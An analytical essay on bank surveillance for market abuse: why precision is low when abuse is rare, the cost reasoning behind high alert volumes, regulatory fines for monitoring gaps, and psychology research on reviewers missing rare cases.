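Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate in the statistical sense. Of all the activity a bank monitors, a share *b* is abusive, and the software flags a share *r* of that. The true alerts are therefore *r* × *b* of everything monitored. The innocent share is 1 − *b*, and the software wrongly flags *f* of it, so the false alerts are *f* × (1 − *b*). Precision is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

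precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a large bank monitors 100 million trading episodes a year, where an episode is one client's activity in one security on one day. Suppose also that 1,000 of these episodes are abusive, so *b* is 0.001%, and that the software flags 90% of the abusive episodes and 0.5% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and the 90% recall is probably higher than real software achieves.

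The software then raises 900 true alerts. It also flags 0.5% of 99,999,000 innocent episodes, which makes 499,995 false alerts. Precision is 900 ÷ 500,895, or about 0.18%, which is about one true alert in every 557.

Even if the software caught all 1,000 cases, precision would rise only to 0.2%. Lowering the false-positive rate would raise precision far more, as the next table shows for the same bank with recall held at 90%.

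| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision | Alerts per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 499,995 | 900 | 0.18% | 557 |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 900 | 1.8% | 57 |
| 0.005% | 5,000 | 900 | 15% | 6.6 |
| 0.0009% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 2 |

For half the alerts to be true, the software could wrongly flag no more than about nine in every million innocent episodes (0.0009%), a limit more than 500 times stricter than the original 0.5%. A rule based on price moves and profits seems unlikely to achieve this, because honest investors make well-timed purchases far more often than nine times in a million.

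The difficulty is plainer when Bayes' rule is written in terms of odds. Before any alert, the odds that an episode is abusive are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *r* ÷ *f*, which here is 90% ÷ 0.5%, or 180. This makes an alert quite strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 556. For an alert to raise the odds to even, it would have to be about 100,000 times as common in abusive episodes as in innocent ones.

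The base rate also explains why a bank's precision tends to fall as it monitors more of its business. 1LoD's 2024 report observed that monitoring employees at the edges of the markets business generates even more false positives. These employees have fewer opportunities for market abuse, so a rule with the same error rates yields fewer true alerts for each false one. Banks have still expanded their monitoring. Between the two 1LoD surveys, the share of banks that monitored their wealth management business rose from 36% to 44%, and the share that monitored retail banking rose from 14% to 22%. The samples are small, but the surveillance heads interviewed also described regulators pressing for wider coverage. A bank could therefore improve its software and still report the same percentage of false alerts because it was monitoring lower-risk employees.

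But the base rate does not justify every poor ratio. Suppose every STOR is right and every other alert is false. Each of the three hypothetical systems below monitors 100 million episodes, and about one in 12,000 of its alerts is true, the ratio that PwC found.

| Situation | Abusive episodes | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse is extremely rare | 46 | 90% | 0.5% | 41 | 500,000 |
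| The software misses nearly all abuse | 1,000 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 42 | 500,000 |
| The software flags far too much | 1,000 | 90% | 10.8% | 900 | 10,800,000 |

One of these banks has decent software and little abuse to find. Another misses 958 of its 1,000 abusive episodes, and the last catches most of them but gives its reviewers 10.8 million false alerts. An outsider who knew only the ratio could not tell the three apart. The bank itself could recognise the last system from the number of alerts, but its records would be almost identical under the other two, with half a million alerts and around 40 reports.

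The low ratio is therefore roughly what we should expect when abuse is rare, but failing software would also produce it. PwC's result supports the claim that banks spend a great deal of effort on innocent activity. It doesn't show how much of that effort better software would save, because that depends on how common abuse is, which nobody has measured.

### From 99% to 95%

Cutting the false-positive rate from 99% to 95% would mean that reviewers read 20 alerts for each real case instead of 100. The surveillance head who doubted the value of this cut may have thought that four percentage points sounded like a poor return on a large project.

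In the example above, finding the same 900 abusive episodes would take 18,000 alerts instead of 90,000, so the bank would review 72,000 fewer alerts a year, a reduction of four-fifths. Going from 99.99% to 99.95% looks like a much smaller change, but it would reduce the work by the same proportion, because the number of alerts per real case would fall from 10,000 to 2,000. Alerts per real case is the more informative number whenever the percentage is close to 100.

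To cut the share of alerts that are false from 99% to 95% without losing any of the real cases it flags now, the bank would have to lower its false-positive rate from about 0.089% to 0.017%. Its software would have to stop flagging about four-fifths of the honest episodes it currently flags. Some of these are easy to remove, such as a pension fund buying shares in all 100 companies in an index. Others look just like insider dealing in the trading data, so removing them would remove real insider dealing too.

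The surveillance head's doubt makes more sense if the improvement comes from stricter thresholds. Suppose the bank raises them until it has only 9,000 alerts, of which 450 are real. False positives again fall from 99% to 95% of alerts, and reviewers have even fewer alerts to read, but the bank now misses half of the abuse it used to catch. If a report to senior management showed only the percentage of false alerts, it would look the same in both scenarios. The bank could check whether the number of escalated cases had fallen too, although with so few cases it can be hard to tell whether a drop comes from the thresholds or from normal variation between years.

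### Abuse that raises no alert

The figures so far describe only what happened after an alert, so they don't count the abuse that surveillance missed. The number of STORs is also a poor measure of how much abuse occurs. The FCA's monthly figures for 2025 ranged from 250 reports in April to 384 in May, but that isn't enough to conclude that market abuse rose by half in a month. Firms reported suspected manipulation of commodity markets 43 times in November, but between three and 16 times in every other month. The November increase could reflect a burst of manipulation, a new alert at one firm, or several firms reporting the same incident.

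Differences between markets are just as hard to interpret. The year's total included 3,421 reports about shares, 173 about bonds and other fixed-income products, and only 25 about currencies. Yet PwC's account opens with currency market manipulation as an example of the scandals that had led to more than $30 billion in fines worldwide. The low number of currency reports could mean that banks have cleaned up currency trading since then, that abuse there is hard to detect, or that the reporting duty covers less of that market.

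Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reason. STORs had risen every year since 2016 but fell in 2019, and the FCA said there might be several reasons, including that some firms had taken more robust steps against financial crime. If those firms had turned away suspicious clients, the fall was good news for them, though the clients may have found another broker. But the total would also have fallen if firms had become more reluctant to report.

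An independent measure has to use market data rather than alerts. The best-known British one is in the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*, which gives the proportion of the year's corporate takeover announcements that followed a significant abnormal movement in the share price. Takeovers are useful here because the buyer usually offers more than the current price, so anyone who knows about the bid in advance has a strong reason to buy shares. The figure for 2025 was 41.1%, compared with a five-year average of 33.74%.

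The statistic cannot show that insiders traded before four in ten takeovers, because a share price may also rise when journalists or analysts correctly guess that a company is a likely target and honest investors then buy. The statistic also misses some insider dealing. It covers only price rises in the two days before the news, so it would not detect an insider who bought a week earlier or who bought too little to move the price. It excludes market manipulation and announcements other than takeovers. The FCA changed the method in November 2024, and the new method produces systematically higher figures, so comparing 41.1% with an older published figure would show a deterioration that might not have happened.

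The FCA publishes two other measures, both of which give much lower figures. One is the share of announcements preceded by abnormal trading volume, and it covers a wider range of price-sensitive announcements. In 2025 this share was 8.1% (154 of 1,898). That was higher than in 2024, though the FCA notes that volatile markets may have contributed to the increase.

The other measure counts trading as potentially anomalous if the participant does not usually trade the security, traded significantly more in the direction of the coming news, and made a significant profit. A good insider-dealing alert would use similar criteria, because they consider the client's own history as well as the price move and the profit. The latest ratio is 5.5%, up from 4.1%, but it covers only trading in the sensitive period before news that moved the price, which was about 0.5% of all the trading considered. Potentially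 anomalous trading was therefore roughly one part in 3,600 of the total, and some of it will have been honest.

The three measures range from 5.5% to 41.1% because they measure different things about different events, and none of them estimates how much abuse took place. Still, they make a low number of reports less reassuring. Share prices moved before about two in five takeovers in 2025, but public data don't show how many of those movements led to a STOR, or how many of the trades behind them raised an alert at a bank.

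Surveillance heads are mostly confident of detecting future abuse, with 93% telling 1LoD so. They may be right, but their alert records cannot confirm it, because a bank that missed nearly all abuse could have the same records as one where little occurred. To find out, a bank has to examine activity that its software did not flag, for example by reviewing a sample from below the alert threshold.

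## Why banks keep alert volumes high

It can be rational for a bank to tolerate a very large number of false alerts. A reviewer needs only a few minutes to close an alert about an honest client's purchase, but if the bank misses a client's insider dealing, it may have to pay a fine, rebuild its systems and search through years of old trades.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a review

Let *p* be the probability that a piece of activity is abusive, *M* the cost to the bank of missing real abuse, and *c* the cost of reviewing one alert. Raising an alert is worthwhile when

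*p* × *M* > *c*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *M*.

If a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer costs £60 an hour, each review costs £10. Suppose the regulator discovers 2% of missed cases, and each discovery costs the bank £1,000,000. A missed case then costs £20,000 on average, so the bank should raise an alert whenever the chance of abuse is above 1 in 2,000 (£10 ÷ £20,000). For the least suspicious activity it flags, the bank would accept almost 2,000 false alerts for each true one.

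Under the insider-dealing rule described earlier, lowering the price-move threshold from 4% to 3% caught one more insider and added 680 false alerts. Reviewing all 681 would cost £6,810, which is less than the £20,000 cost of an average miss, so the bank should lower the threshold. Lowering it again to 2% would catch the last of the ten insiders and add about 940 false alerts, which would cost roughly £9,400 to review. That is also worthwhile, and the bank would end up with about 2,520 false alerts and ten true ones. If an average miss cost only £5,000, the bank would keep the threshold at 4%.

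The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise abuse. If they wrongly closed half of the true alerts, the average alert would save the bank half as much, and the limit would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A bank with unreliable reviewers should therefore raise fewer alerts.

At £10 each, reviewing the 12,000 alerts behind each STOR in PwC's survey would cost £120,000. The reviews would be worthwhile for a bank if each STOR reduced its expected penalties and other costs by at least that much. £120,000 is a lot for one case, but some of the penalties described below run to hundreds of millions of dollars.

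### Takáts's theory of "crying wolf"

A bank faces a similar choice when it decides whether to send a report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models that choice for money laundering and finds that heavier fines can leave the authorities knowing less.

In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. It can pay to monitor the transfer, which gives it a signal that is usually right, and then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, not the signal, and decides how thoroughly to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer.

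Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and the signal is right 80% of the time. It marks 260 transfers as suspicious, of which 80 are laundering and 180 are legitimate. Of the 740 it doesn't mark, 20 (2.7%) are laundering. Suppose also that a report costs the bank £100, monitoring costs £14 per transfer, and the government uncovers the truth about 5% of unreported transfers.

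If the bank does not report a transfer that looks innocent, its expected fine is 2.7% × 5% × the fine. For a fine of £74,000, this comes to £100, the cost of a report. With a fine above £74,000, the bank saves money by reporting transfers it believes are innocent. With a fine below £10,000, it has too little reason to pay for monitoring. The table gives the results of Takáts's equations for three fines.

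| Fine for an unreported case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering cases prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | Does not monitor | 0 | n/a | 19 |
| £50,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 260 | 31% | 47 |
| £100,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10% | 19 |

The government uncovers the truth about 185 transfers in every row. With a fine of £50,000, it can use the reports to decide where to look, so it uncovers the truth about 57% of the reported transfers and 5% of the others. When the bank reports everything, the government has to spread the same effort evenly, as it would with no reports. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics on which tax revenue eventually falls as tax rates rise.

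Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a £100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and the bank would then report everything only if the fine passed £148,000. Takáts also argued that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would investigate more and banks would already face a greater risk of a fine.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Takáts used American data from 1996 to 2004, a period in which fines rose steeply. The number of SARs from banks and similar institutions grew by about 45,000 a year after 2001, up from 20,000 a year before. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model, but the attacks of September 2001 changed many things at once, and prosecutors may have had other reasons for bringing fewer cases.

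*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) provides a stronger test, using data from Italy. It compares how reporting changed at banks after the authorities inspected them with how it changed at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This suggests that pressure from regulators can produce useful reports as well as defensive ones. The result is consistent with Takáts, because the curve rises before it falls and Italian banks may have been on the rising part.

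According to *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), the United States and Europe moved from fixed rules towards a risk-based approach because of fears of useless reports. Under this approach, firms concentrate on the customers and activities they consider most dangerous.

### Many SARs, few STORs

The theory fits SARs much better than STORs. Takáts quotes a 2005 warning from FinCEN that firms were becoming convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. Between 2001 and 2004, the yearly increase in American banks' SARs was almost 12 times the 3,806 STORs that the FCA received in 2025. Those STORs amount to about 15 per working day, which is few enough for a regulator to read.

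A firm risks a fine for failing to file either kind of report, and none of the penalties described below was for reporting too much. One of the model's assumptions therefore seems to hold for both kinds, but two others fit STORs less well.

Takáts assumed that a short report cannot convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. That was a fair description of the American SAR, a three-page form that took between half an hour and three hours to complete. A STOR requires so much detail that some firms put off filing it, and the detail should help the FCA tell strong suspicions from weak ones. A weak STOR therefore takes a bank more work to produce than a weak SAR and does less to obscure the strong ones.

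Takáts also assumed that a bank can protect itself by reporting more, but most of the fines in the market abuse cases below were for gaps in monitoring. To close such a gap, a bank has to monitor more activity, which produces more alerts. Sending extra STORs about the trades it already monitors does not close the gap.

In market abuse surveillance, most false alarms probably occur inside the bank. When software raises 12,000 alerts for each STOR, an alert gives the reviewer very little information, just as an indiscriminate report gives the government very little. But the government bears most of the cost of useless SARs, while the bank pays for its own alert reviews, which gives it at least some reason to limit false alerts.

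### What regulators have penalised

U.S. Bank instead limited its alerts to match its staffing. The case concerned money laundering rather than market abuse, but it is unusually well documented. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how, from at least 2009 until 2014, the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month and capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators.

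The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity, because it had sampled activity below its alert thresholds since 2007. In the year to November 2011, an average of half the sampled cases led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the sampling in April 2012.

Since two reviews were enough to produce a SAR, the case for more alerts was very strong. But new investigators would have cost money at once, while a penalty was uncertain and years away. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 30 more investigators would have cost $15 million over five years. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a law firm's summary, puts the penalties from four American authorities at $613 million. Some of that was for other failings, but on these figures, saving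 the salaries made financial sense only if the chance of such a penalty was below about 2.5%.

The main fault was in detection, because the caps prevented alerts that the bank should have investigated. Review also failed. In June 2013 the bank found that its wire transfer monitoring had flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and that staff had reviewed fewer than 100. When the bank went back over part of the period, it filed more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million.

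Senior compliance staff had concealed the problem. The chief compliance officer removed mention of the caps from a presentation to the chief executive, and in a 2013 memo the bank's anti-money-laundering officer described its programme as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on its regulator. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Personal penalties like this one add to the incentive to keep alert volumes high, since a compliance officer who cuts alerts does not keep the money saved but may share the blame for missed misconduct.

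In August 2022 the FCA fined Citigroup's international broker, Citigroup Global Markets, £12,553,800, also for failures in detection. The regulator had asked the firm in January 2015 to assess its market abuse risks and use the results to plan its surveillance. The firm sent a gap analysis in August 2015, but did not start a risk assessment for the Market Abuse Regulation until December 2017, 17 months after the regulation took effect.

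In the meantime, the firm's staff built a spreadsheet with a row for each type of abuse and a column for each product, and coloured each cell red, amber or green to show how well surveillance covered it. In June 2016, the compliance team that advised the trading desks refused to approve an early version, and a week later it marked the firm's project to implement the regulation as complete. By August 2017, the spreadsheet showed several hundred gaps but did not rank them by risk, so the firm could not tell which to close first.

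In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, fined JPMorgan $250 million because faults in its data had left billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues unmonitored (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve fined the bank a further $98.2 million, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. In May the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, added a $200 million fine but let JPMorgan offset half of it against the earlier penalties (CFTC, 2024), so the bank paid about $448 million in all.

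JPMorgan checked every quarter that some of its order and trade data were complete, but it exempted feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that these were a "golden source" and needed no testing. On one American exchange, billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021 never reached its surveillance software. Most of them came from three algorithmic trading firms that used JPMorgan's access to the exchange. The bank discovered the problem only in 2021, while connecting to a new exchange.

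In March 2026 the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank, a small London broker, £338,000 in a case that combined a data fault with poor calibration. The firm had introduced a new system for clients to trade contracts for difference in June 2024. Until October, none of the trades on that system, worth about $3.05 billion in total, reached the surveillance software. According to *Notice in a nutshell*, a summary of the case by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the FCA itself noticed two clients who had bought shortly before important news and made about £2 million between them. When the firm later ran the missing trades through its software, it got 2,916 alerts, including 2,723 for insider dealing.

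Even after the firm connected its data, its software missed possible insider dealing by another client, whom the FCA identified in February 2025. The client had made £3,359,841 on news of a possible sale, about ten times the firm's fine. The software had flagged the size of the orders, but its insider dealing rule looked back only five working days, the same window as the illustrative rule earlier. Besides paying the fine, the firm bought a new surveillance system, hired specialists and closed its contracts for difference business.

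Some recent British fines were for problems other than alerts. In 2025, for example, the FCA fined Sigma Broking for inaccurate transaction reports, the records of trades that firms must send to the regulator. It had also fined Sigma in 2022, partly for failing to identify 97 suspicious trades.

Regulators in these market abuse cases penalised firms mainly for failing to generate alerts, and much less for closing alerts wrongly. Interactive Brokers is a partial exception, because its reviewer saw one of the suspicious trades. Missing data may be easier to prove than poor judgement. A surveillance head who studied these cases would conclude that the bank should cover more venues, products and clients, which would add alerts, but would learn much less about the danger of careless review.

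### When a regulator asks why there are so few alerts

Banks also worry that a low number of alerts will attract regulators' attention. Thought Networks' *Expert insights on surveillance in the age of AI*, the record of an industry roundtable, reports that some firms had seen the FCA query low volumes of alerts for spoofing and for front-running, which is trading ahead of a client's order. A bank that improves its software and removes thousands of false alerts might therefore face more questions than one that leaves them in place. The firms objected that alert volume is a poor measure of surveillance quality. They preferred a measure such as how much investigation goes into each alert.

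This account comes from the firms and does not show that the FCA treats a low alert volume as a failing. The FCA is more careful in the newsletters that Appiah quotes. In one, it suggested that firms watch for changes in how often an alert occurs, since a change may mean the settings no longer suit the business. Its warning against copying other firms' settings also covered their average number of alerts.

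Dinosaur Merchant Bank shows why a regulator might ask about a fall in alert volumes. Its trades rose by about 45% while its alerts fell by 42%, so alerts per trade fell by 60%. The monthly compliance reports to the board did not compare alert volumes over time, so the directors could not see the drop. The directors also had no breakdown by alert type, which would have shown that there were no insider-dealing alerts. The firms' preferred measure, how thoroughly reviewers investigate alerts, would not have exposed the fault, because reviewers can investigate every alert thoroughly while a whole trading system goes unmonitored.

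The firms are right that volume is a poor measure of quality, but a sudden change in volume is still useful evidence of a fault. A bank that has removed false alerts should be able to show which ones it removed and how it checked that they were false. Producing that evidence takes work, so a cautious bank may prefer to keep the alerts. A later section describes better measures than volume.

### How much banks fear a penalty

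In a 2026 1LoD survey, 67% of surveillance heads said the risk of regulatory sanction did not limit their bank's ability to move quickly to more effective, risk-based surveillance, up from 59% two years earlier. This is consistent with the finding that only 7% rated regulatory pressure a high challenge. If the sample was about 27 firms, 67% is 18 of them, and the rise from 59% could easily be due to chance.

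Other answers in the survey suggest more caution. In communications surveillance, 52% of firms (14 of 27) would not use a risk assessment to exempt anyone in scope from monitoring. 1LoD found no pattern by size or type of bank, and attributed the reluctance to fear of regulators and the culture of compliance departments. Only nine of the 27 firms said that the risk of sanctions limited them, so at least five monitored everyone while saying that it did not. These firms may have had other reasons, such as wanting to detect bullying and harassment as well as market abuse, or they may be so used to being cautious that they no longer notice it.

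The FCA's public position gives banks some room to reduce false alerts. Richard Littlechild, who oversees secondary markets at the FCA, welcomed more sophisticated alerts that take account of context. But Littlechild also wrote in the foreword to the survey that firms with unmonitored risks and no plan to address them were far from meeting the regulator's expectations. Banks already under close supervision told 1LoD that they had less freedom because regulators' teams made detailed demands.

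How banks handle different kinds of alert may be better evidence than what they say about fear. 1LoD found that banks use software to filter message alerts aggressively because they consider those alerts less valuable. They still rely on large human teams for trade alerts, and some are opening more offshore sites to house those teams, because they believe that missing a real case among trade alerts would be much more serious. This fits the cost inequality, which predicts that a bank will pay people to read more false alerts when it expects a miss to cost more.

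## How analysts review alerts and how well people spot rare cases

Having people review thousands of false alerts is worthwhile only if they recognise the alerts that point to real abuse. A reviewer looks for an innocent explanation and judges whether it is good enough. This often takes a few minutes for a message and perhaps half an hour for a trade. Experiments with radiologists and fraud analysts suggest that people miss a substantial share of rare cases, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of market abuse analysts.

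### One alert from opening to closing

Suppose a dentist with an account at a British broker buys 20,000 shares in a small engineering company at £3.00 on a Tuesday. On Thursday morning the company announces that a larger rival has agreed to buy it, and the shares rise from £3.00 to close at £3.90. The 30% rise gives the dentist a gain of £18,000, so the purchase meets every condition of the illustrative insider-dealing rule. The software raises an alert overnight, and a first-level reviewer opens it on Friday.

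The alert contains little more than the client's name, the trade, the price move and the announcement. The reviewer has to collect the rest from other systems. Banks rarely publish their procedures in detail, but the questions might look like this:

| Question | Where the reviewer looks | A reason to close | A reason to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did investors already expect the news? | News archive, earlier price moves | A newspaper reported the takeover talks on Monday | Nothing appeared before Thursday |
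| Is the trade normal for this client? | The client's trades over the past year | The dentist buys about £60,000 of a small company's shares most months | The dentist held only index funds and sold them all to buy |
| How did the client place the order? | Order records, recorded calls | The client asked for a low price and waited | The client wanted the shares at once, at any price |
| Did connected people trade too? | Accounts with the same address or adviser | Nobody did | Two relatives bought on the same day |
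| Does the client have a link to the company? | Account-opening forms, public records | Finding no link is weak evidence | The dentist's sister is the company's lawyer |

Monday's newspaper report would probably be enough to close the alert, since it gave the dentist an obvious honest reason to buy. The other answers are harder to weigh. People sometimes sell their index funds to bet on one small company, and most of them have no inside information.

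Reviewers can easily give too much weight to the last question. In 2022 the FCA described firms that escalated an alert only if they found an obvious link between the client and the company or the source of the information. A link can strengthen the suspicion, but the FCA warned that the absence of one is not necessarily enough to close the alert. Brokers can look up directorships, but they have no record of who their clients' friends are. In the Bidstack case, the account was in Kerai's name but Hirani worked for the company, so a search for links between the account holder and Bidstack might have found nothing.

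A reviewer who sees nothing suspicious records the reasons and closes the alert. A poor note might read, "Client profited from takeover news. No link to issuer. Closed." It restates the alert and adds only that the client had no link to the issuer, which the FCA considers insufficient. The reviewer at Interactive Brokers who attributed a client's profit to the rise in the share price left a similar record. A better note would give reasons that a colleague could check: the client had bought similar amounts of shares in small industrial companies in nine of the past twelve months, a newspaper had named the company as a takeover target the day before the purchase, and no connected client had traded.

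If the dentist had sold the index funds and no newspaper had mentioned the company, the reviewer should pass the alert to the senior investigator. The FMSB suggests that the surveillance team also share information with the anti-money-laundering team, which may have its own suspicions about the account. The senior investigator might find an innocent explanation in a recorded call, or learn that the dentist had made two other well-timed purchases that year. For suspicions that emerge only from a series of trades, the FMSB describes investigators gathering evidence into a "case" over a longer period. Firms may want to investigate their own employees more thoroughly than clients, but the FCA has reminded them that this should not delay a STOR.

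Spoofing alerts require different work. The reviewer needs to know what other traders could see when the client placed the large orders, and whether the client had a plausible reason to cancel them. 1LoD's list of tasks in trade investigations includes comparing activity across trading venues and assessing the trader's strategy.

The outcome of an alert can depend on which analyst reviews it. The FCA found that some firms' procedures told analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what those signs were or which information to consult. Analysts at these firms sometimes relied on insufficient or incorrect information and closed alerts they should have escalated, and the firms struggled to treat similar alerts consistently. Detailed instructions help, but an analyst who only works through a checklist may miss something that is not on it. The FCA acknowledged that firms may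 want to leave room for initiative.

### How much time a reviewer has

The dentist's alert could take well over an hour if the reviewer listened to every call and examined every connected account. The time available for each alert depends on the number of alerts and reviewers. A global bank estimated for 1LoD that a bank like itself would have 650,000 message alerts and 65,000 trade alerts a year. If that bank had 20 reviewers for each kind of alert, each working 7.5 hours a day for 220 days a year, each group would have 1,980,000 minutes a year (20 × 220 × 450).

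| | Message alerts | Trade alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per year | 650,000 | 65,000 |
| Alerts per reviewer per day | 148 | 15 |
| Minutes per alert | 3 | 30 |

These times are averages, so a few long investigations leave less time for the other alerts. If one trade alert in 50 took a full day, the other 49 would get about 22 minutes each, and meetings and training would reduce that further. But software that removed four-fifths of the message alerts before anyone read them would raise the time for each remaining one from 3 minutes to 15.

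The assumption of 20 reviewers matters just as much. With 50 in each group, a message alert would get nearly 8 minutes and a trade alert about 76. A bank large enough to have 650,000 message alerts may well employ more than 20 people to read them, but few firms in 1LoD's survey do:

| Full-time staff reviewing alerts each day | Trades | Written messages | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 60% | 80% | 58% |
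| 21–50 | 22% | 15% | 31% |
| 51–100 | 7% | 5% | 7% |
| More than 100 | 11% | 0% | 4% |

The 7% for voice teams of 51 to 100 people is the remainder after subtracting the other three figures from 100%. Monitoring voice takes more people than monitoring written messages, partly because recordings of trading floors are hard to understand. One head of surveillance told 1LoD that the machines are "as bad as a human being" when the recordings are terrible.

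The newer PwC survey reports an average of nearly 50,000 analyst hours a year, which is about 30 full-time people at 1,650 hours each. By this rough check, the 40 reviewers in the example are a reasonable number for a large bank.

Many reviewers work far from the traders they monitor. About half of trade, message and voice surveillance staff are in financial centres, 30% are offshore, and 15–20% are "nearshore", in cheaper places closer to the main markets. These shares have barely changed since 2024. Offshore teams do much of the first-level review of messages, while escalated cases more often go to staff in the financial centres.

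The FCA found that some British firms had outsourced their surveillance, often to another part of their own group, and did little or nothing to check the quality of first-level review. In a few cases, the British compliance team knew almost nothing about the group's surveillance and, after the FCA asked about it, discovered that it was ineffective for the British business.

These volumes also determine how often a reviewer sees a real case. A trade reviewer in the example handles about 3,250 alerts a year. If one in 12,000 led to a STOR, as in PwC's combined figures, the reviewer would see one about every 3.7 years. Even at one in 1,100, the most favourable estimate for trade alerts in the earlier calculation, the reviewer would see only about three a year. Some reviewers would leave the job without ever escalating an alert that led to a report.

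### Misses increase when targets are rare

Psychologists have studied how a target's rarity affects people searching for it. They call the share of cases that contain the target its prevalence. For an analyst reviewing alerts, prevalence is the software's precision.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known experiment on how well people spot rare targets in 2005, using simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, and 30% when targets appeared in 1% of them (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Later experiments found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and signs of cancer.

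The clearest evidence from professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study.

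The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work but 12% in the later session, where half of the images showed cancer. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, all six readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs of cancer were visible in the images.

The two sets of readings differed in setting as well as prevalence, since the first were part of clinical work and the second took place in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would make the difference in results harder to explain by anything other than prevalence. But the radiologists knew they were being tested in the second session, and that may have made them more careful.

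Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies are for each item, so a player could be used to finding illegal items and still miss an unusual one. Similarly, a reviewer who escalates possible insider dealing several times a year might never have seen manipulation of a commodity benchmark.

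Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* compared miss rates for three kinds of lesion and found no increase for rare ones, even among novices. The task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who have pressed the "absent" key many times in a row can press it again before they have taken in the image, which may explain some of the misses in other experiments. A reviewer who has to write down reasons is less likely to make that mistake.

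### A higher bar, or a shorter search

When targets are rare, people could miss them more often because they require stronger evidence before reporting one, or because they stop looking sooner. Kunar and colleagues describe a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which both happen.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, distinguishes between how well people can tell targets from everything else and how much evidence they require. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 alerts are abusive, and that a reviewer mentally scores each alert by how suspicious it seems. Scores average 0 for innocent alerts and 2 for abusive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer escalates every alert that scores above a set threshold.

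| Bar for escalation | Abusive alerts escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 of 10 | 1,585 of 9,990 |
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 227 of 9,990 |

The reviewer distinguishes the two kinds equally well in both rows. Raising the bar from 1 to 2 avoids 1,358 needless investigations but misses about three more cases of abuse. When abuse is rare, a higher bar reduces the total number of mistakes, so setting one isn't necessarily careless. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much harm a miss does, as it does for the software's thresholds. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about reporting flying saucers, which is usually unwise, whereas missing a cancer can be fatal.

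A higher bar explains only part of their results. If the bar were the only difference, false alarms should have risen from 20% to about 42% as misses fell from 30% to 12%. They rose only to 27%, which suggests that the radiologists were also better at telling the images apart in the laboratory. With 50 healthy cases, though, the estimate is imprecise.

Inattention may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls in 1,420 images. The T appeared in 10% of the images for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the images, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. Among the 60 people whose data they used, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group in most of their analyses.

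Volunteers did this long, dull task at home for £12, so their minds may have wandered more than professionals' would. But a surveillance reviewer with 148 message alerts a day also has a repetitive job. If inattention causes most of the misses, varying the work might help more than telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

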